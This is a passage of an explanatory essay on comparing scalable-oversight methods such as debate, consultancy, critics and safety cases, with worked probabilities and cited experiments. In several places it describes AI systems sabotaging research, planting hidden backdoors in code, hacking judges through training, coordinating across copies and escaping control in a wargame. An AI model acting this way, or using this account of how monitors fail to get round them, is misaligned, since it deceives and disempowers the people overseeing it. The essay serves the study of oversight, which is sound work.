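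Dai also pointed out that any one debate may use only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If only eight of the 1,000 questions concern the clinic's booking program, Bob can overrule all eight, and Alice cannot win no matter how good her argument is. Measuring ε over a narrower set of questions would avoid this, but the developer would then need to know how reliable people are within that set.

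Irving's rule, prover-estimator debate and the main single-AI proofs all have trouble with a security proof that fails if any line is wrong. Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments, and the main single-AI proofs need computations that still give the right result when some answers are wrong. Combining the three methods would not solve this problem, because they would reject or fail to handle much the same true claims.

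### Remedies that depend on each other

Remedies can also strengthen one another by serving different purposes. In weak-to-strong supervision, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping the strong model will learn the pattern behind the labels instead of copying every mistake. Suppose a weak judge labels 10,000 programs and gets a fifth of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, they contain no pattern for the strong model to learn, and it may become more accurate than the judge. But if the judge always approves programs with faults like the clinic's double booking, the strong model can learn to approve them too.

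Debate could supply what this training lacks. An opponent who points out the double booking corrects the judge's label on every such program, and training can then overcome the random mistakes that remain. But if the debaters exploit the same bias in the judge each time, such as a preference for long answers, the strong model can learn the resulting pattern of errors. Kenton and colleagues' experiments come close to this combination because they used a weaker judge's verdicts on debates to train a stronger solver. However, the verdicts served as rewards for the solver's own attempts, so the experiments did not test whether a strong model trained on a fixed set of labels avoids repeating their mistakes.

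*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines more parts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The sketch concerns an AI that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by faking results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, on tasks that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

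| Component | What it contributes | What it leaves to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A reward that is highest for honest answers when both AIs play well | Training may not reach good play |
| Evidence about exploration | Reason to think that the AI is not avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | The reward may still favour false arguments that neither AI can refute |
| A protocol that resists obfuscated arguments | Nearly the same verdicts as a debate that covered every possible argument | These verdicts are only as good as the human answers they rest on |
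| Good human input | Answers without large systematic errors | The AI may behave differently in use |
| Continued training during use | An error rate that stays low as the work changes | Some errors get through before each update |
| A low-stakes setting | Too few opportunities for those errors to add up to serious harm | Uses in which a few errors can be disastrous |

Buhl and colleagues sum up the lower half of this chain by saying that if the training signal rewards what people want, continued training makes the AI pursue it closely enough, provided that a few mistakes do little harm.

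Some of these parts achieve much more together than separately. Debate alone would not reveal that an AI was withholding its best arguments during training. Evidence that the AI has tried every rewarding strategy would help, but if the reward is poor, thorough exploration may find more of the judge's errors. Exploration is safer with a good reward, and it helps training find the behavior that reward favors.

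But a chain of conditions like this also fails if any one of them fails. If each of the first four had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get the evidence about exploration, and they leave a blank where the evidence that small errors will not change the conclusions should go. They also expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

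Even the debate protocols have not yet been combined. Cross-examination exposes a debater who switches between two senses of a word, but prover-estimator debate does not. Buhl and colleagues chose prover-estimator debate because it resists obfuscated arguments, and they hope a later protocol can do both.

The last step depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, ten or more occur together in about one in nine million runs. But if the AI takes 100 bad actions in one run out of 100 and none in the others, the average is the same and sabotage can succeed in one run in 100. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to stop the AI from building up errors across runs, but they note that copies of one system might coordinate without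 communicating.

They also propose that developers check the finished paper with several debates in a row and use it only if it passes all of them. With the error rates from the first example, five debates with independent errors would let through 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, of the bad papers and reject 41% of the good ones. If all five debates missed the same flaws, 20% of the bad papers would still get through.

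An AI could still cause harm even if every answer it gave passed. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes an AI that steers research away from one promising direction, or prepares a program for a later backdoor, through answers that are each reasonable, so no single debate might find anything wrong. Pfau's team was looking for a training game that would make the AI's choices among equally good answers look random to a set of tests, so that it could not use those choices to pursue a hidden aim.

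There is still little evidence on how such combinations perform. In a sabotage-detection experiment reported in November 2026, adding debate helped little, and splitting up the investigation produced a gain within the noise. Buhl and colleagues say that their own argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that research on alignment safety cases departs from practice in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. In the debate sketch, a new protocol or a more capable model could break a link that previously held, so developers would have to keep checking the whole chain.

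Buhl and colleagues suggest adding separate arguments for safety, based on tests of the AI's behaviour or on study of its internal workings. Three independent arguments that each had a 30% chance of being wrong would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time. But if all three assumed that the AI behaves the same whether or not it detects a test, and that assumption had a 20% chance of being false, they would all fail at least 20% of the time.

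## What would show that one remedy is strictly better

A developer choosing between debate, decomposition and a critic would like one that is never worse than the others. One remedy dominates another if it is at least as good in every relevant combination of task, judge, budget and strength of the overseen AI, and better in at least one. Dominance is much harder to show than a genuine gain, which requires only fewer wrong verdicts with the same budget in a single setting.

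Suppose researchers compare two remedies on three kinds of task, with three judges, three overseen models and three budgets, which makes 81 combinations. If judges are right about 80% of the time, each remedy needs about 3,200 verdicts per combination for a standard error of one percentage point on the difference, or about 260,000 verdicts per remedy across all combinations. AI judges can give that many, but human judges would be too expensive. Researchers who use human judges will usually have to make a narrower claim, for instance that one remedy is better for programmers who review code for up to an hour. All researchers also need to choose the conditions before they see the results, because almost any remedy will look strictly better if they drop the conditions where it did worse.

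### A protocol that every user would prefer

Suppose protocol A accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, while protocol B accepts 70% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. Anyone who has A can imitate B by flipping a random quarter of A's verdicts. The share of good outputs accepted is then

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70,

and the share of bad outputs accepted is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. Nobody who has A needs B, because B is only A with added noise.

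Economists call B a "garbling" of A. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that every user who reasons correctly about probabilities can do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision, if and only if B is a garbling of A. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the theorem in this form. If B is not a garbling of A, somebody has a use for which B is better.

Now take a protocol C that accepts 99% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones.

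| Protocol | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Wrong verdicts per 100 if 5 are bad | If 20 are bad | If 50 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 99% | 40% | 3 | 8.8 | 20.5 |

C gives fewer wrong verdicts than A if fewer than about 23 in 100 outputs are bad, and more above that. If accepting a bad output does five times as much harm as refusing a good one, C is better only below about 6 in 100. Neither protocol is strictly better, because users can trust A's approvals more and C's rejections more. A is 9 times as likely to approve a good output as a bad one, compared with about 2.5 times for C. But C is 60 times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one, compared with 9 times for A. Randomly flipping some of one protocol's verdicts cannot reproduce the other's error rates.

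Overall error rates can also hide differences between kinds of fault. Suppose 10% of bad programs have the clinic's double-booking fault. A could accept all of these, catch every other bad program, and still accept only 10% of bad programs overall. B might accept 30% of the bad programs of each kind. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid double bookings would then prefer B, so researchers need to compare error rates for each kind of fault that users care about.

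Blackwell's theorem also assumes an ideal user. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, states that seeing two things is more informative than seeing only one of them. A judge who reads a solution and a critique should therefore never do worse than one who reads only the solution, since the judge could ignore the critique. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, one small model became much less accurate after reading debates. Researchers therefore have to compare real judges' verdicts, not just the information the judges receive.

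### When the overseen AI adapts

The theorem takes a protocol's acceptance rates as fixed, but training an AI on the verdicts changes its outputs and can change those rates. This doesn't change the ranking if B is A with random flips. If A accepts an output with probability *a*, B accepts it with probability 0.25 + 0.5*a*, so B rewards the same outputs as A, but half as strongly.

But B could also reach the same overall rates by making different mistakes. If a trick that fools A but not B becomes common through training, A might come to accept 95% of bad outputs while B still accepts 30%. A test before training would have given the wrong ranking.

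Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured such changes by training two small models on school mathematics with rewards from fixed judges that did not see the correct answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, while the judges accepted many more wrong solutions.

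For the smaller of the two models, Qwen2.5-3B initially accepted 27% of wrong solutions and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 28%. Later in training, these figures were 86% and 76%, so Llama was ten points better. The initial test was still somewhat useful, because Qwen2.5-7B accepted the fewest wrong solutions both before training (16%) and afterwards (47%). But a developer who chose between the other two on their initial scores could easily have picked the worse one.

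Economists study a similar problem, called moral hazard, in which an employer has to motivate a worker whose effort is hard to observe. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) reviews when Blackwell's ranking holds in these problems. Gjesdal showed in 1982 that it can fail when the worker's action also changes the worker's attitude to risk, and Grossman and Hart showed in 1983 that it holds for a standard class of problems. Training an AI adds a difficulty, because the AI can find tricks that the developer did not think to list among its possible actions.

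A protocol can also give better incentives without dominating in Blackwell's sense. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) gives an example of two information sources that Blackwell's theorem cannot rank, although one always gives an expert better incentives. Something similar can happen with A and C. If an accepted output earns a reward of 1, a good output earns on average 0.80 more than a bad one under A and 0.59 more under C. Suppose the developer deducts 0.70 for the extra computing that good work takes. Good work then earns 0.10 more than bad work under A but 0.11 less under C, so C trains the model to do bad work. The developer might still prefer C for checking finished outputs if few of them are bad.

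### Matching the cost

A remedy usually takes more computing than a single verdict, and researchers could use the same computing in simpler ways. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, and a debate that takes five times as much computing raises this to 78%. If the judge instead gave five verdicts with independent errors, the majority would be right 84% of the time, which is better than the debate. But if the five verdicts mostly repeated the same errors, the majority might be right only 72% of the time. Researchers have to run the vote to find out whether the debate is more accurate for the same computing.

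Giving each method the same limit is not enough to show that one is better, because the methods may use different amounts. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compares a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate in which two AIs criticise and revise each other's work. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens (several hundred words) per question, but they used different amounts, so the paper calls this limit a ceiling and not a budget. It also notes that voting is often hard for this kind of debate to beat.

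A remedy can pass such a test. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model criticises another's reasoning step by step. With the same amount of computing, this method beat a majority vote among five answers by 5.0 percentage points on difficult science questions and 8.3 points on programming. Both papers measure the accuracy of a model's answers rather than of a judge's verdicts, but researchers can also match the amount of computing when they study oversight.

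If debate takes ten times as much computing as a critic but half as much of the reviewer's time, which one is cheaper depends on wages and computing prices. A remedy is cheaper for every developer only if it uses no more computing or reviewer time than the other, and less of at least one.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Many debate experiments compare debate with forced consultancy, in which the AI cannot choose its answer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this baseline makes debate look better than it is. Roger proposes letting the AI choose its answer, training it to be as convincing as possible, and then adopting whatever answer it chooses. This can work even if the AI is inclined to mislead people, as long as the truth is easier to defend.

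For example, suppose a judge accepts 70% of arguments for right answers and 50% of arguments for wrong ones. Forced consultancy gives the right verdict 60% of the time. If these odds hold for every question, an AI that knows them and wants to convince the judge always defends the right answer, so a developer who adopts its choice is always right. If the odds are reversed on 30% of questions, the AI defends the wrong answer on those, and the developer is right 70% of the time, compared with 54% under forced consultancy.

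Khan, first author of the 2024 experiments with persuasive debaters, objected that nothing in consultancy guarantees the truth an advantage. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept either, but a judge in a debate would compare them and could choose only one. Another reply to Roger's post was that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which the debaters also choose their positions. Elasky and colleagues later made such a comparison.

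Khan and Roger disagree about how often a false argument, read alone, convinces a judge more than a true one. Researchers can measure this on questions whose answers they know. Until they have measured it for a given judge and task, they should compare debate with both forms of consultancy.

Open consultancy has its own weakness as a test. Today's models usually defend the right answer when they can choose which one to defend, so a judge can score well by believing everything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that a remedy should beat simple deference to the AI. They ran two studies in which people knew that the AI was right most but not all of the time. In one, with 192 participants, GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Reading its arguments for both answers before talking to it gave people no overall advantage, though it helped when GPT-4 was wrong.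 In the other, people could check the AI's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. Suppose someone knows 20% of the answers and the chatbot is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. With that strategy, they would score 80% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75) without checking any of the chatbot's arguments. The benefit disappears once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

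### Whether a protocol rewards the truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight.

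They propose to measure how much more an AI earns by telling the truth. For each question, they run the protocol once with an AI that defends the true answer and once with an AI that defends a false one. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*₂ the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*₁ − log *p*₂.

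If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0, which correctly shows that lying works as well as telling the truth. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) and so runs from −2 to 2. Their experiment used 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, argued. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. A judge who saw no argument scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the AI, scored 0.28 to 0.37.

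Compared with a judge working alone, debate widened the gap between belief in the truth and belief in a lie by seven to nine percentage points. Consultancy narrowed the gap by more than 40 points, so comparing debate only with consultancy would have greatly exaggerated debate's benefit. The exact figures mean little because the experiment used so few questions and a single judge. More rounds of debate made no significant difference.

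Averages can also hide the questions on which lying earns more reward than telling the truth. Suppose the truth earns more on 95 of 100 questions and a lie earns more on the other five. The average ASD may be high, but an AI that always picks the answer with the higher reward will lie on those five. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst scores, since a single accepted lie could be disastrous. They also note that their method relies on models that lie convincingly when told to, and on questions with known answers.

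### How oversight changes as the AI pulls ahead

To show dominance, researchers also need to compare remedies across AIs of different strengths. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which does the overseeing, and a usually stronger "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They tested many pairs of language models in four games:

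- In Mafia, five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers and the Guard is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, and a third model decides whether it succeeds against the Guard.

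They gave each model a rating for each role using Elo scores, a system from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is *H* and the Guard's is *G*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player with a 400-point lead wins ten games for every loss. Engels and colleagues then estimated how each rating rises with a model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They used these trends to calculate how often a Guard could successfully oversee a model 400 points above it in general ability.

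| Game | Successful oversight at a 400-point gap | What happens as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guards improve faster than Houdinis |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters' ratings stay flat |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdinis improve faster than Guards |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis' ratings stay almost flat |

These success rates generally fall further as the overseen AI gets stronger. Debate appears to do best partly because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of the debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, the judge's advantage over a coin toss is less than two percentage points, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. The games also involve different tasks, so the table cannot show that debate is strictly better than the other remedies.

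The calculation allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose Guard and Houdini ratings both rise point for point with general ability, and the target is 400 points above the trusted model. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis, a single step succeeds half the time. With two 200-point steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game gives no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Nested oversight can therefore improve a protocol that favours the overseer, but it makes a neutral one worse.

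Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive but did not train them to. In Backdoor Code, the stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because their backdoors were harder for the Guards to spot. A model trained against the Guard might learn to hide its backdoors better, so the real trend could be worse.

A single number for the gap may also be too simple. In one of Wang's two comparisons, the judge was 6.3 times the size of the model in training, and in the other it was 4.9 times, yet the judge with the larger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Judges from three different families also differed widely in how far they could be fooled, though all had seven or eight billion parameters. Wang had too few pairings to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap, so researchers comparing remedies should vary the judge and the overseen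 AI separately.

*FormalJudge* (2026) uses such a design to test an oversight method based on formal verification, in which a program checks precise logical conditions. The experiment pairs four sizes of judge with four sizes of agent and tests how well each method detects deception by the agent. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew, while the formal method stayed above 90% accuracy for every size of agent. This comes closer to dominance than most results, though only for one family of models and the six kinds of deception in the test. The method also requires somebody to express what matters as precise conditions, which is difficult for a question such as whether a research project is worth doing.

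### A ranking that depends on the judge

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which the two AIs cooperate. The AIs look for the exact point on which they disagree and examine the evidence, and either may adopt the other's answer. After at most five rounds, a weaker judge reads the exchange. The questions came from very difficult exams, and the researchers kept only those on which exactly one AI was initially right.

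Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method and 49.2% of the time with debate. But when the researchers compared three judges for one pair of AIs, the better method depended on the judge. The weakest judge did 6.3 percentage points better with the cooperative method, while the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn more from an open dispute. This comparison used only 367 questions, so differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Even so, the results don't support the claim that either method is strictly better.

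The judge also contributes little to the cooperative method's success. The AIs agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are generally honest. If the AIs agreed on a lie, a judge who behaved this way would accept it.

Simpler baselines weaken the result further. Choosing at random between the two AIs' answers would have been right half the time, about as often as judges were after a debate. Always trusting the better AI would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the cooperative method, but a developer would have to know which AI is better. With one of the two pairs of AIs, the cooperative method was right more often than the better AI, 67.6% to 64.9%. Cooperation between honest AIs may produce better answers in some cases, but that does not make it a better way to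 oversee AIs that might be dishonest.

### Testing where nobody knows the answer

All of these comparisons use tasks with known answers, but developers need oversight most for work whose correct answer nobody knows. So they have to test remedies on substitute tasks and hope that the remedies rank the same way on the real work.

One substitute is sandwiching. It rests on the hope, as *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, that a remedy that raises non-experts to expert level would also raise experts above their own level. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a non-expert may improve by learning facts that experts already know, while an expert overseeing a superhuman AI needs facts that no person knows. Leike considers sandwiching less general than planted flaws, because it works only on tasks that some experts can judge reliably.

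Planted flaws can come closer to real work, but researchers have to choose them carefully. When Leike presented results on flawed summaries, a listener asked whether the planted flaws were easier to find than those in AI-written summaries. Leike agreed that people tend to plant flaws that are not very hard to find, and suggested having AIs plant them or keeping only those that people miss. But if researchers keep only flaws that unaided people missed, the test is biased against unaided judges, and any remedy looks better by comparison. Such flaws are fairer for comparing two remedies with each other.

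The same AI should not both plant the flaws and help the judge. Leike notes that a judge could ask the assistant whether an output looks like someone asked an AI to plant a flaw in it.

Some of the unedited originals also contain real faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose 20 of 100 original programs are faulty. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20, but the experiment would count them as false rejections, so a worse reviewer who accepted all 100 would score better. Experts therefore need to re-examine the originals that reviewers reject, although they may not be able to settle every case.

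Researchers can also use questions whose answers arrive later. Judges might assess a research proposal before anyone runs the experiment, or a program before it has been in use for a year. This tests judgment on real work and makes the answers harder to leak. But the answers arrive slowly, and may never arrive for research nobody funds or faults nobody notices.

Comparing two remedies' verdicts on the same outputs can reveal errors without knowing the correct answers. If the verdicts differ on 20 of 100 outputs, one of them is wrong each time, so the two error rates add up to at least 20%. The comparison does not show which remedy is worse, and agreement is only weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, because both remedies may make the same mistakes.

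It helps if researchers decide beforehand what would count as failure. Valentine, a co-author of the 2024 experiments with persuasive debaters, proposed having GPT-5 debate before a GPT-4 judge that could see all the same material. If debate did not improve GPT-4's accuracy on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, he said, he would think less of debate. A convincing demonstration that one remedy is better than another would need a similar commitment and would meet these conditions:

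- The researchers choose the tasks, judges, overseen AIs and budgets in advance, and report every combination.
- Each remedy uses the same amount of human time and computing, and also has to beat a judge working alone, a majority vote, open consultancy and simple trust in the AI.
- The researchers report false acceptance and false rejection separately for each important kind of fault.
- They vary the judge and the overseen AI independently, and widen the gap until at least one remedy fails.
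- They train the overseen AI against each remedy and then measure the error rates again, including with AIs that try to deceive the judge.
- The ranking is the same on tasks with known answers, on realistic work with planted flaws, and on questions whose answers arrive later.
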